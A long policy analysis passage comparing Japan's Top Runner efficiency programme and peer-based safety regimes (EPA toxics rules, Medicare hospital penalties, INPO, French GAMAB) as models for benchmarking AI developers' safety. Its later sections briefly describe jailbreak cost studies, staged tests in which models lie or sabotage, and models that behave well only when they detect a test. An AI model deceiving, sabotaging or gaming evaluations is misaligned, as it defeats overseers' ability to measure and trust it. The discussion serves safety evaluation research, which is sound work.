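The Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, part of the economy ministry, runs the programme and describes the procedure in its handbook, *Top Runner Program* (2015). The agency can propose a product if people in Japan use it in large quantities, it consumes a lot of energy in use, and its efficiency particularly needs to improve. There must also be an accepted way to measure that efficiency. Many commercial machines remain outside the programme because nobody has an objective test for them.

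A subcommittee of the ministry's energy advisory committee decides whether to set a target for a product and, if so, sets up a working group. Nagata, in *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances*, describes the members as specialists from universities and research organisations, industry associations and consumer associations. Siderius and Nakagami (2012), in *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS*, add trade unions and note that some meetings are closed to protect companies' confidential data. The group usually takes about a year and publishes a draft for comment. The legal steps take another six months.

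With the industry's help, the working group measures the efficiency of every model on the market and looks for the best, leaving out products too unusual to make a good standard. It excludes custom-made goods, models that a company probably sells below cost to improve its image, models whose safety and reliability nobody has properly assessed, and models with a rare technology whose future is uncertain. It also excludes models that may be efficient only because they lack features buyers want, if just one or two of them exist. These exclusions require judgement, so manufacturers can still dispute them. The group does consider the technology in excluded models later, when it estimates how far efficiency could rise by the target year.

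A 15-inch television uses less electricity than a 21-inch one, so a single limit based on the smaller set would drive the larger one off the market. The group therefore divides products into classes, or writes the target as a formula that depends on size, volume or weight. Nagata reports that in one class of widescreen liquid-crystal televisions with digital tuners, the most efficient models used 7.9S − 42 kilowatt-hours a year, where S is the screen size in inches. The group took off 5 per cent for expected technical progress and set the target at 7.5S − 40. That allowed a 20-inch set 110 kilowatt-hours a year and a 40-inch set 260, plus about 14 more for an extra function such as a built-in recorder.

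The allowance for progress was only 2 per cent for rice cookers and 1 per cent for microwave ovens. These targets nearly match the best model of the day, and officials expect most of the gain to come from the rest of the market catching up. The group also checks that lower running costs would make up for any increase in the purchase price well within the appliance's lifetime.

The target year is three to ten years ahead. Manufacturers need time to design new models and invest in equipment, and Nagata explains that in the first round officials left room for at least two model changes. Siderius and Nakagami put the average gap between setting a standard and its target year at 5.6 years.

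### An average backed by publicity

A manufacturer complies if the average efficiency of everything it ships in a class reaches the target. It can keep selling a popular but inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones to make up for it. The agency wants this rule to preserve variety and give manufacturers a reason to promote their most efficient products, since each one sold raises the average.

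For air conditioners, whose efficiency is the cooling or heating delivered per unit of electricity, the average is

(q₁ + q₂ + …) / (q₁/e₁ + q₂/e₂ + …)

where q is the number of units sold of each model and e is its efficiency. Suppose a company sells 600 units with an efficiency of 6 and 400 with an efficiency of 4. Its average is 1,000 / (100 + 100) = 5, slightly lower than the ordinary average of 5.2, because the inefficient units use more of the electricity. If customers had instead bought 500 of each, the average would be 4.8, and the company would miss a target of 5 without having changed either product.

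Siderius and Nakagami criticise judging compliance by a company's average. Testing one product cannot show whether the company complies, so the government depends on the sales figures that companies report. In practice, though, manufacturers have often treated the target as a minimum for each product. Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, found a marked lack of televisions below the target as the target year approached.

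The sanctions are mild. If a company falls well short of its target, the minister can first advise it to improve, then publish that advice, and then order it to comply. A company that disobeys the order faces a fine of at most 1 million yen. The minister acts only against firms above a certain size (500 air conditioners a year, for example) and first considers why the company missed the target and how it did in other classes. Nagata thinks the fine matters far less than the damage to a company's reputation. Siderius and Nakagami agree that "blame and shame" works well with Japanese manufacturers and importers, but they doubt it would work as well if foreign or lesser-known brands gained a larger share of the market.

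### Expected and achieved gains

The programme grew to 31 products by 2015, including insulation and windows, and to 32 by November 2025, according to Kim's *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (2025). Kim describes the same rules that appear in the 2015 handbook.

Most products have beaten their targets. According to bigEE, an online guide to energy efficiency in buildings, the ministry had expected an average gain of 35 per cent for 13 of the 23 product groups that the programme covered in 2010, and the companies achieved 48 per cent. The table gives some individual results from Kim, from Siderius and Nakagami, and from Japan's Energy Conservation Center (ECCJ 2006).

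| Product | Period | Expected gain (%) | Achieved gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Small air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4 | 16.3 |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5 | 55.2 |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0 | 43.0 |
| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0 | 60.6 |
| Petrol cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9 | 72.5 |
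| Oil-filled transformers | 1999–2006 | 30.3 | 13.1 |

Siderius and Nakagami attribute the poor result for transformers to a shift in the market towards larger ones, which lose more energy.

The agency calculates percentage improvements from output per unit of energy for cars and air conditioners, but from energy used for refrigerators and televisions. A car that goes from 10 to 15 kilometres per litre counts as a gain of 50 per cent, although it burns only 33 per cent less fuel. By the same arithmetic, the 67.8 per cent gain for air conditioners means about 40 per cent less electricity for the same cooling, whereas the 55.2 per cent for refrigerators is a 55.2 per cent cut in energy used. An average across product groups therefore combines two different measures.

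The refrigerator figure has a different problem. Average consumption fell from 647 to 290 kilowatt-hours a year between 1998 and 2004, but the test conditions were easier than normal use. For example, the automatic ice maker was switched off. When the industry tried a more realistic test on six models, all of them used far more electricity. The second round started from an average of 572 kilowatt-hours in 2005, almost twice the 2004 figure, presumably mainly because the test had changed.

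### Air conditioners

The working group set the first targets for small wall-mounted air conditioners in 1998, based on the best models of 1997 and 1998, with a deadline in the year to September 2004. The average small unit then delivered about 3 units of cooling or heating per unit of electricity, and the target for the smallest class was 5.27. Kubo, Watanabe and Kojima (2016) found in *Should Energy Efficiency Be Traded Off for Other Product Attributes?* that 59 per cent of new 2.5-kilowatt models beat the target in 2002 and 83 per cent in 2003. Companies also stopped making about 70 inefficient 2.8-kilowatt models, according to Nagata. The average efficiency of small units rose to 5.05.

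Companies improved efficiency mainly by fitting larger heat exchangers, so the indoor units grew. By 2007 the largest were about 17 per cent bigger in cross-section than the largest in 2000. Officials and manufacturers worried that they would no longer fit in Japanese homes. The regulator's second set of targets, fixed in 2006, was therefore lower for units up to 800 millimetres wide and 295 millimetres high. In the smallest capacities, these units had to reach 5.8 on a new year-round measure of efficiency, and larger units had to reach 6.6.

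Companies moved into the easier class, and from 2009 most new 2.5-kilowatt models were small enough to qualify for it. Kubo and colleagues found no sign in the sales data that buyers disliked large indoor units, so the concession may have been unnecessary. It probably also explains part of the second round's shortfall, when efficiency rose by 16.3 per cent instead of the expected 22.4. As Siderius and Nakagami explain, the official forecast assumes that each class keeps its share of sales. If sales move to the easier class, the overall gain falls short even when every class meets its own target. (Car targets vary with vehicle weight, which gives car makers a similar opening.)

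The standard doesn't reward a company for exceeding its target, but a better efficiency label can increase sales. Since 2000, air conditioners have carried a label showing their efficiency as a percentage of the target, and since 2006 they have also carried a rating of one to five stars. In the same sales data, Kubo and colleagues found that buyers responded more to the labels than to the efficiency measures behind them.

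### How much would have happened anyway

Technology was improving before 1998 and would have kept improving without the programme. An early cost-benefit analysis by the economist Kainou found large net benefits, but Arakawa and Akimoto object that it credited every improvement to the standards. Instead, they compared yearly rates of improvement for air conditioners.

| Period | Improvement per year (%) |
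|---|---|
| Before the programme (1988–1998) | 0.9 |
| First round (1999–2004) | 3.4 |
| Between rounds (to 2005) | 0.2 |
| Second round (2006–2010) | 2.6 |
| After the second round (2010–2013) | 0.1 |

Efficiency rose quickly when companies had a target to reach and hardly at all in between, which is the best evidence that the standards had an effect. But there is no comparison country, as Scotland was for the English hospitals, and the slow years have other possible explanations. Arakawa and Akimoto think the main components had almost reached their technical limits by 2006. Companies may also have had no reason to release better models until a new target was on the way. The first round's rate adds up to about 22 per cent over six years, far less than the official 67.8 per cent. The official figure comes from a test under fixed conditions, while Arakawa and Akimoto seem to have used annual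 electricity consumption.

The two rounds also differed in cost. Arakawa and Akimoto found no detectable effect of the first standard on prices, but the second raised them by an estimated 19 per cent, or about 21,000 yen per unit in 2010. Over both rounds through 2040, with future savings discounted at 3 per cent a year, the programme saves money for every tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids, but the second round alone costs 26,800 yen per tonne. The rule of matching the best product doesn't set a point at which to stop tightening the standard, and the procedure's cost check evidently did not prevent a second round that was probably not worth its cost.

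The television results suggest that some targets were easy. The standard took effect in April 2012, but the average set introduced in 2011 was already 40 per cent more efficient than the standard required. A stimulus programme also encouraged people to replace their televisions in 2010 and 2011, and prices were falling fast, so the standard can't explain all of the improvement.

Amano and Ohashi found a more troubling problem in the same market, the ratchet effect, in which companies lose the incentive to do well now because good results raise their own future targets. The regulator chose the 2012 targets around February 2009, and companies knew roughly when this would happen, partly because an industry group supplied the data. They also knew that selling a very efficient set before then would raise the target for every company, including their own. The efficiency of the best new sets jumped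 just after February 2009.

A jump alone could be a coincidence, so Amano and Ohashi estimated what it cost each company to bring out more efficient sets and simulated what the companies would have sold under different incentives. They concluded that holding back was common. A company with a cost advantage might in theory release an excellent product early to force its rivals to meet a harder target. An earlier version under the same title, Amano (2016), had argued that such companies were willing to do this, and that holding back was more likely in concentrated markets or where companies' costs were similar. The later version found no evidence that any company had reason to push the target up, however much costs differed.

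Holding back also distorts the official results. If companies delay their best models until after the regulator has measured the market, the target will be too low and the later improvement will look too large. Companies that beat their forecasts by a wide margin may have done so partly because the starting point was artificially poor.

Siderius and Nakagami compared the programme with the European Union's Ecodesign rules, which set a minimum that every product must meet, usually at the level with the lowest lifetime cost for the buyer. They found the two schemes about equally ambitious. The required improvement per year was 9.3 per cent in Japan and 7.8 in Europe for televisions, 3.9 and 10 for air conditioners, and 4.2 and 4.7 for refrigerators. Expected savings were 11 per cent of household electricity in Japan and 16 per cent in Europe. These figures are mostly forecasts with different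 baselines and test methods, so they can't settle which scheme works better, but they make it hard to argue that the top-runner rule demands much more than an ordinary minimum. Japan's requirements weren't obviously updated faster either, since successive ones were 6.0 years apart on average, compared with 4.9 years in Europe. Siderius and Nakagami think the programme's appeal in Europe rests partly on an idealised picture of it, and Nordqvist (2007) found that the version discussed in Germany differed substantially from the Japanese original.

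Estimates of the programme's total effect are weak. Siderius and Nakagami report that Nordqvist (2006), in *Evaluation of Japan's Top Runner Programme*, cited expected savings of between a sixth and a quarter of the national target, but warned that the figures were unreliable because it was unclear what they were measured against. bigEE credits the programme and its labels with raising appliance makers' research spending by 9.5 per cent, apparently an estimate by Hamamoto, but this doesn't show whether the research went into efficiency or other features. Inoue and Matsumoto (2019), in *An examination of losses in energy savings after the Japanese Top Runner*, point out that household electricity use went up even as appliances became more efficient. The programme limits what a product of a given size uses, but not how many products people buy, how large they are or how long they run them.

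My reading of this evidence, if a single judgement is wanted, would be generous to the first round and cautious about later ones.

### What the design needs, and what AI safety has

Electricity use is an unusually good measure for the programme because it is what the government wants to reduce. Even so, the laboratory test for refrigerators was inaccurate for years. The industry could correct it because people can meter a refrigerator at home and compare the reading with the laboratory's. An AI model's safety score cannot be checked this way, because catastrophes are too rare to test it against.

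The programme also requires a standard test before a product can enter. Developers and outside researchers run many safety tests on AI models but have not agreed on one that measures overall safety, so AI safety would not yet qualify under the programme's entry rules.

Having many product models lets the working group exclude unusual ones and still have a best product to base the target on. Amano and Ohashi's data cover 854 televisions, and 16 companies were making refrigerators under the programme in 2004. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, each with a few current models. If the safest model had an unusual design, a regulator would have very little to compare it with when deciding whether it was the leader or a special case.

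Manufacturers also need to know how to reach the target. Television and air-conditioner makers buy many of their parts from the same suppliers, so they can often buy the technology behind the best product. Some AI safeguards are similarly available, such as filters that screen requests for help with weapons. For other problems, such as models that behave well only when they detect a test, no developer has a dependable solution for others to copy, and even the best performance on the market may be poor.

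Target years suit products that change slowly. Servers' power use per unit of computing speed fell from 0.17 to 0.007 watts between 1997 and 2005. Siderius and Nakagami cite computers as a case where performance rose so fast that the standard stopped being a useful guide. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a target five years away would apply to systems that nobody had in mind when the regulator set it.

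Of the programme's features, the shipment-weighted average would transfer worst to AI. Electricity use adds up, so an efficient air conditioner in one house makes up for an inefficient one next door. But someone who wants help with a weapon will look for a developer's least safe model, however few other people use it, and the safety of the popular models doesn't make up for that. A top-runner rule for AI would therefore have to apply to each model separately, a change Siderius and Nakagami also recommend for Japan's appliances.

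## Peer-based standards where lives are at stake

A poor result in the Top Runner programme wastes electricity, but some regulators and industries have made similar comparisons where a poor result can injure or kill people. These are closer to what a relative benchmark for AI safety would involve. American officials have compared factories on toxic emissions and hospitals on infections. The American nuclear industry reviews its own plants, and French rules require each new urban railway to be compared with those already running.

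### Toxic air pollution

The Clean Air Act of 1970 originally used an absolute standard, requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit each hazardous air pollutant to a level that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026), the agency had to assess a substance's health risk before setting a limit, and for some carcinogens it could not find a concentration that posed no risk. By 1990 it had listed eight pollutants and finished standards for seven.

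Congress rewrote the programme that year. It named 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to regulate one industry at a time, starting from what the cleanest plants already achieved. The statute sets the minimum for existing plants at the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent, or by the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. EPA can set a tighter limit after weighing the cost, but it cannot use cost to justify a looser one.

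Suppose an industry has 100 plants, and the cleanest 12 emit between 2 and 4 grams of benzene per tonne of product, with an average of 3. The other 88 plants have to cut their emissions to 3 grams, and so do those among the cleanest 12 that emit more.

The 12 per cent average leaves out plants that first reached the lowest achievable emission rate within roughly 18 months before the proposed rule or 30 months before the final one. A company that installs outstanding equipment just before EPA surveys its industry therefore doesn't immediately tighten the limit for everyone. This weakens the incentive to hold back that Amano and Ohashi found among Japanese television makers.

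In an industry of only five, the rule for small industries sets the floor at the average of the whole industry, because the best five include everyone. For the five invented developers with safety scores from 0.5 to 0.9, the floor would be 0.7, which A, B and C already meet. Under the rule for new plants, it would be 0.9, the highest score. AI models are replaced so quickly that most would soon count as new, so a law on this pattern would amount to a top-runner standard without the years of notice.

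### The second step

Even the cleanest plants in an industry may cause cancer among their neighbours, so Congress kept a health standard as a backstop to the relative one. A Senate committee said in 1989 that health-based limits would remain available "for especially serious pollution problems". Within eight years of setting an industry's floor, EPA must estimate the remaining risk and tighten the limits if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety. For carcinogens, the statute requires this step unless the most exposed person's added lifetime risk is below one in a million. The Congressional Research Service explains that, in practice, EPA must eliminate risks above 100 in a million, can ignore those below one in a million, and weighs cost and feasibility in between.

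With the steps in this order, plants cut their emissions while scientists were still working out the risk. EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards for Major Sources of Toxic Air Pollutants* gives timely reductions as the purpose of the first phase. The agency has issued standards for more than 100 categories of source since 1990, after regulating only seven pollutants in the previous twenty years. Comparing plants probably explains much of the faster pace, but Congress also supplied the list of pollutants and a timetable that required standards for 40 categories within two years and for all of them within ten. The number of standards also doesn't measure how many illnesses they prevented.

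EPA has to review the available technology at least every eight years, but the Act requires the risk review only once. This became a problem with ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. A 2016 assessment found it far more carcinogenic than the agency had thought. EPA had regulated sterilisation plants since the 1990s, but after that assessment it estimated that the lifetime cancer risk near some of them was as high as 6,000 in a million, sixty times the level it treats as unacceptable.

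The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) reports that EPA carried out a second risk review for its 2024 rule on these plants, reasoning that the Act requires one review but does not forbid more. The program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* records that in July 2025 the Trump administration gave 41 facilities two extra years to comply. In March 2026, EPA (2026) proposed to repeal the rule, arguing that it had never had authority for a second review. Attorneys general from 15 states and the District of Columbia oppose the repeal. If the new interpretation prevails, EPA will be able to tighten limits under this part of the Act when equipment improves, but not when scientists learn that a pollutant is more harmful than they believed.

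An absolute step also needs somebody to keep estimating the risk. For decades, communities had relied on the EPA's regular estimates of cancer risk from air pollution to hold polluters to account, but the 2026 figures were missing (Mulkey, 2026, *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*).

Plants can also leave the comparison by cutting their emissions. A plant that emits less than 10 tons a year of any one pollutant, and less than 25 tons of all of them together, generally faces a weaker standard with no risk review. Under a 1995 policy, EPA kept plants under the strict standard even if they later cut their emissions below those thresholds. The agency dropped the policy in 2018 and restored it in 2024 for seven persistent pollutants, and Congress overturned that restoration in 2025. Supporters thought ending the policy would give plants a reason to cut emissions, while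 opponents feared that plants would let them rise again.

### The hospital penalty

Medicare pays hospitals by diagnosis, but it also penalises them for harming patients. Since October 2014 its Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program has cut payments by 1 per cent to the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores. According to *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, the official description by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the infections that count include those from intravenous lines, urinary catheters and two kinds of surgery. The score also includes an index of complications such as pressure sores and blood clots. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) puts the penalties at over $300 million a year.

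Since the 2018 fiscal year, the agency has scored hospitals on each measure by how many standard deviations they are from the average, after capping extreme values. If every hospital halved its infections and complications, the scores would stay the same and the agency would still penalise a quarter of hospitals.

The cut-off also concentrates the incentive on the few hospitals near it. A hospital with $200 million in Medicare payments loses $2 million if it ranks just inside the worst quarter and nothing if it ranks just outside. Hospitals far from the cut-off in either direction gain little from a modest improvement.

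Chance has a large effect on the results of hospitals near the line. If equally safe hospitals each expect four infections of some kind in a scoring period, about one in nine will record seven or more by chance alone, and about one in eleven will record one or none. A hospital that expects 40 would almost never record 70, so chance matters most where the numbers are small. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research which found that the programme gave different scores to hospitals whose performance was statistically the same.

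They also tested how much the penalties depended on the scoring formula, which changed every year. They scored a single set of results for 1,704 hospitals in 14 states under the rules for each fiscal year from 2015 to 2018. Each formula penalised 426 hospitals. The 2015 and 2016 formulas penalised nearly the same hospitals, but only 40 per cent of those penalised under the 2016 formula were also penalised under the 2017 one. Of the penalised hospitals, 15 per cent were in the worst quarter under all four formulas. The weight of accidental punctures during surgery in the complications index, for example, fell from 38 per cent in 2017 to less than 1 per cent in 2018. The sample probably exaggerates the instability, because most of the penalised hospitals in it had reported no infection data, so their scores came entirely from that index. The agency generally announced the changes after the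 period they covered had ended, too late for hospitals to respond.

Some kinds of hospital also do worse than others year after year. Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, found among 3,117 hospitals that major teaching hospitals serving many poor patients were twice as likely to pay the penalty as non-teaching hospitals without many poor patients. The penalised hospitals may be less safe, or their patients may be sicker than the formula allows for. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *38 top-rated hospitals hit with Medicare penalties*, 38 of the 764 hospitals that the agency penalised for 2022 were also among those it ranked best in the country.

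Researchers can test whether the penalty itself makes patients safer by comparing hospitals just on either side of the cut-off, which are nearly alike except that one group lost money. Gai reviews one such study of about 15 million Medicare patients between 2014 and 2016, which found no significant improvement. The penalty was associated with 0.16 fewer targeted conditions per 1,000 stays, compared with an average of 2.72 at penalised hospitals, and the margin of error ran from 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more. Deaths and readmissions did not change significantly either.

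Every hospital faces the threat of a penalty, so comparing hospitals on either side of the cut-off would miss any improvement the threat produced in all of them. Sheetz and colleagues looked at trends instead. Using a registry of Michigan surgical patients from 2010 to 2018, they found no improvement beyond what was already under way, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program is not associated with additional patient safety improvement*. Andrew Ryan, the study's senior author, questioned whether the programme should exist in the University of Michigan's *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes*.

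Gai compared infections after the two kinds of surgery that count towards the score with infections after other operations, before and after the penalties began. The main estimates for colon surgery ranged from 2.9 fewer infections per 1,000 operations to 4.2 more, depending on the comparison, and none was statistically significant. The infection rate for colon surgery was over 100 per 1,000 on this measure, so the study could have missed a fall of a few per cent. The same surgical teams may also have become more careful with every operation, which would hide an effect.

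Wood, Beauvais and colleagues (2024), whom Gai cites, did find significant reductions among 2,896 hospitals between 2013 and 2020, but they had little data from before the programme to check the existing trend. On balance, the penalty seems to have led to little improvement at the hospitals that paid it, and the effect of the threat on other hospitals is less certain.

### Nuclear plants that grade each other

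American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to police safety at their own plants. Its review teams include staff from other utilities. When a team finds a serious enough gap, INPO documents the gap and its causes and works with the plant to close it, as INPO officer Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

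INPO also gives each plant a numerical grade. It shares the grades among the utilities' chief executives but not with the public, and they affect what a plant pays for insurance. In his slides, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists the grades, their confidentiality, industry pressure, insurance rates and the personal involvement of chief executives among the reasons the system works. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Jim von Suskil, an executive at the utility NRG Energy, said that chief executives "are really challenged by their peers" about their results.

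The grades are less purely relative than the hospital scores. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities helped write INPO's performance objectives and committed to meeting them. In principle, every plant could do well. The comparison happens when an executive with a poor grade has to face colleagues with better ones.

Those colleagues have a reason to care, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The NRC report gives this shared exposure as the motive for setting up INPO. A utility therefore wants its worst-run peer to improve, unlike a hospital, which gains if another hospital drops into the worst quarter in its place.

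The industry's record since then is good. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, describes twenty years of steady improvement in worker safety, public safety and reliability. It credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong government regulator, INPO, and a shift in government rules toward the largest risks. The effects of these factors are hard to separate because no comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO.

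The absence of another Three Mile Island is also weak evidence. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If the risk of a serious accident were one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 64 per cent, and if the risk were twice as high, it would still be 41 per cent. A better test would be whether poorly graded plants improved faster than their records predicted, but the confidentiality that makes executives candid also prevents outside researchers from running it.

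Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, complains that INPO has no way to balance safety against cost and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. Membership is voluntary, and Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining.

### At least as safe as the last one

French engineers have a simpler rule for railways, called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which European railway standards recognise. A new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. French law now uses the phrase "overall at least equivalent". A 2003 decree applied the principle to new urban systems such as metros and trams, and a 2017 decree continues it, according to *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide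 from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for this kind of transport.

The word "overall" allows trade-offs. Suppose an existing metro has 10 serious injuries per billion passenger-kilometres, 6 from falls onto the track and 4 from everything else. A driverless line with doors along the platform might have 1 from falls and 6 from everything else. It passes because its total is 7, although it has more injuries from causes other than falls. The operator has to demonstrate that the line meets the standard before it opens. In some cases, an earlier STRMTG guide requires an independent assessor to evaluate the method of demonstration and the state to approve it.

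GAMAB compares a system with its predecessors, while yardstick competition compares it with its contemporaries. If every developer's models become less safe, the peer average falls, but a regulator applying GAMAB would still reject any new model that was less safe than comparable ones already in use. Each accepted system is at least as good as the one before it, so the reference can slip over time only if regulators misjudge a case.

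But the rule limits the risk of each system, not the total. Ten lines that are each as safe as the first and carry as many passengers injure ten times as many people. The rule also needs a comparable predecessor. Van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, warns that railways are introducing many new and complex techniques, and that deciding which risks are acceptable has become vital to the companies involved. A comparable predecessor would be even harder to find for AI. An older model too weak to help anyone build a weapon is a very safe reference, and a far more capable model might never match it, however good its safeguards.

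Van Veen notes that serious rail accidents in Europe are very rare, but this is weak evidence of GAMAB's effect on safety. The principle applies before a line opens, so there are no accident figures for the designs that engineers changed or abandoned because of it.

### What the four cases share

Each comparison relies on something inspectors can observe or estimate much more often than disasters occur. Factories emit continuously, hospitals record many infections, and railways carry enough passengers for regulators to estimate an injury rate. Nuclear accidents are too rare to compare plants by, so INPO grades how each plant operates, and its grades are useful only if good practice prevents accidents. Frontier AI has the same problem, but its inspectors lack the decades of operating experience that help nuclear inspectors tell which practices matter.

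In three of the four cases, a public authority can also overrule the comparison. EPA can tighten a floor that leaves too much risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act against a plant whatever its INPO grade, and the French state decides whether a railway may open. Medicare's penalty depends on rank alone, and researchers have found the least benefit from it. That evidence does not show that the lack of an override is to blame. The penalty is much the easiest of the four to test because it has a sharp cut-off, thousands of participants and public data, and the others might look no better under the same scrutiny.

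Somebody also has to decide who belongs in the comparison, and firms have a stake in that decision. A factory can move into a category with weaker rules, and a railway operator can argue about which existing line counts as equivalent. INPO's trouble with start-ups is the closest parallel to AI, since outsiders know least about new entrants. A benchmark that only established firms have joined gives a regulator no information about the rest.

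## Measuring safety well enough to compare developers

American officials can measure emissions from a factory chimney, and French engineers can count injuries on existing railways. Officials comparing AI developers would first have to settle what to measure. They could test how well a model resists misuse, or how often it behaves harmfully or deceptively in staged situations. They could also inspect how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, or grade the commitments in its safety framework. Each of these is only an indirect measure of the probability of a catastrophe.

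### What the candidates measure

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break the safeguards on four developers' leading models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the models. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest, although the strongest may have weaknesses that its attacks missed.

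A price is more useful than a refusal rate, because attackers can keep trying. If a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting an answer. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they would need a model's answers to succeed, and whether anyone would stop them in time. It depends on other developers too, since an attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's.

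Tests of a model's own conduct are harder to interpret. Researchers put the model in an invented situation where lying or sabotage would help it reach a goal, and count how often it does either. Because they choose difficult situations, a model that lies in 5 per cent of them may lie far less often in ordinary work. It may also lie more often in untested situations. The counts can still rank models if those that behave worst in tests also behave worst elsewhere, but there have been too few serious incidents to check this.

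Poor security could cancel out a developer's other safety scores, because someone who steals the model weights can remove the safeguards. Outsiders also know less about security than about any other part of safety. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could not assess what companies spend on protecting their weights, because companies rarely disclose it. They looked instead at how companies assess cybersecurity risks.

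Grading safety frameworks is the least direct way to measure safety outcomes, because it assesses what a company intends to do. A good framework may still lead to good decisions.

### How AILuminate grades a model

MLCommons, a nonprofit association that builds AI benchmarks with companies and universities, runs a safety test called AILuminate. Testers send a chatbot prompts that a malicious or vulnerable person might write, in 12 hazard categories including violent crime, suicide and unqualified medical advice. The official test in each language uses 12,000 private prompts, and MLCommons publishes another 12,000 for practice. A set of evaluator models checks each answer against the rules, and the score is the percentage of answers that violate them.

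*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of the grades depend on how that percentage compares with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference, both overall and for each hazard. The last column below shows the boundaries from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft edition that adds deliberate attacks on the safeguards. Those boundaries imply a reference rate of about 15.4 per cent.

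| Grade | Violating answers | Boundaries in the jailbreak edition |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to half the reference rate | 0.1–7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more | above 46.3% |

Under these boundaries, only the top grade is an absolute standard, and a chatbot that gave violating answers to a fifth of the prompts would still earn a grade of "Good".

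Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference models to become safer over time, which would make the other grades harder to earn. Large commercial models are graded against small free ones, so the biggest developers have less control over the standard than they would if MLCommons averaged their own results. They still have some control, because Google, Meta and Microsoft make small open models as well as large ones. If one of those small models set the reference, making it safer would tighten the standard for its maker's own flagship. Shleifer avoided this problem by leaving each firm's own result out of that firm's benchmark.

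MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems from 2024. None was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Google's small Gemma 2 9b was Very Good, ahead of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Two Mistral models were each graded Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output, so the grade depends on the whole product, not just the model.

Ghosh and colleagues think the evaluators' mistakes are the largest source of error. They designed the evaluators to miss as few bad answers as possible, which means many false alarms, and the resulting error band can span several grades. Comparing a chatbot with the reference models cancels out much of this bias, because the evaluators make the same mistakes on both. The bias remains in the absolute grade, where an evaluator that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 would put a perfect chatbot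 at the limit for an Excellent.

AILuminate also tests only single prompts, from users who are not expert attackers. When MLCommons attacked 39 unnamed systems in the benchmark's jailbreak edition, 35 received a lower grade than without the attacks, and none was graded above Good. In a separate study described by Ghosh and colleagues, the company PRISM Eval adapted its attacks to the target, and their success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. Attacks that worked on one system often did worse on others, so a ranking based on a fixed list of attacks may partly reflect which attacks the testers chose.

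The benchmark's developers have been open about such problems. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), a study of how benchmarks mislead their users, grew out of a list of ways AILuminate's predecessor could give people a false sense of safety. MLCommons describes the jailbreak edition's evaluator error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", which presumably include fining a developer.

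### Grading the company

The AI Safety Index grades companies instead of models. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers from nine companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each of six domains, which together cover 37 indicators, from bug bounties to military use. They graded against absolute standards, so a company's grade need not change when its rivals improve. To get each company's overall score, the institute counted an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the domain scores.

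| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
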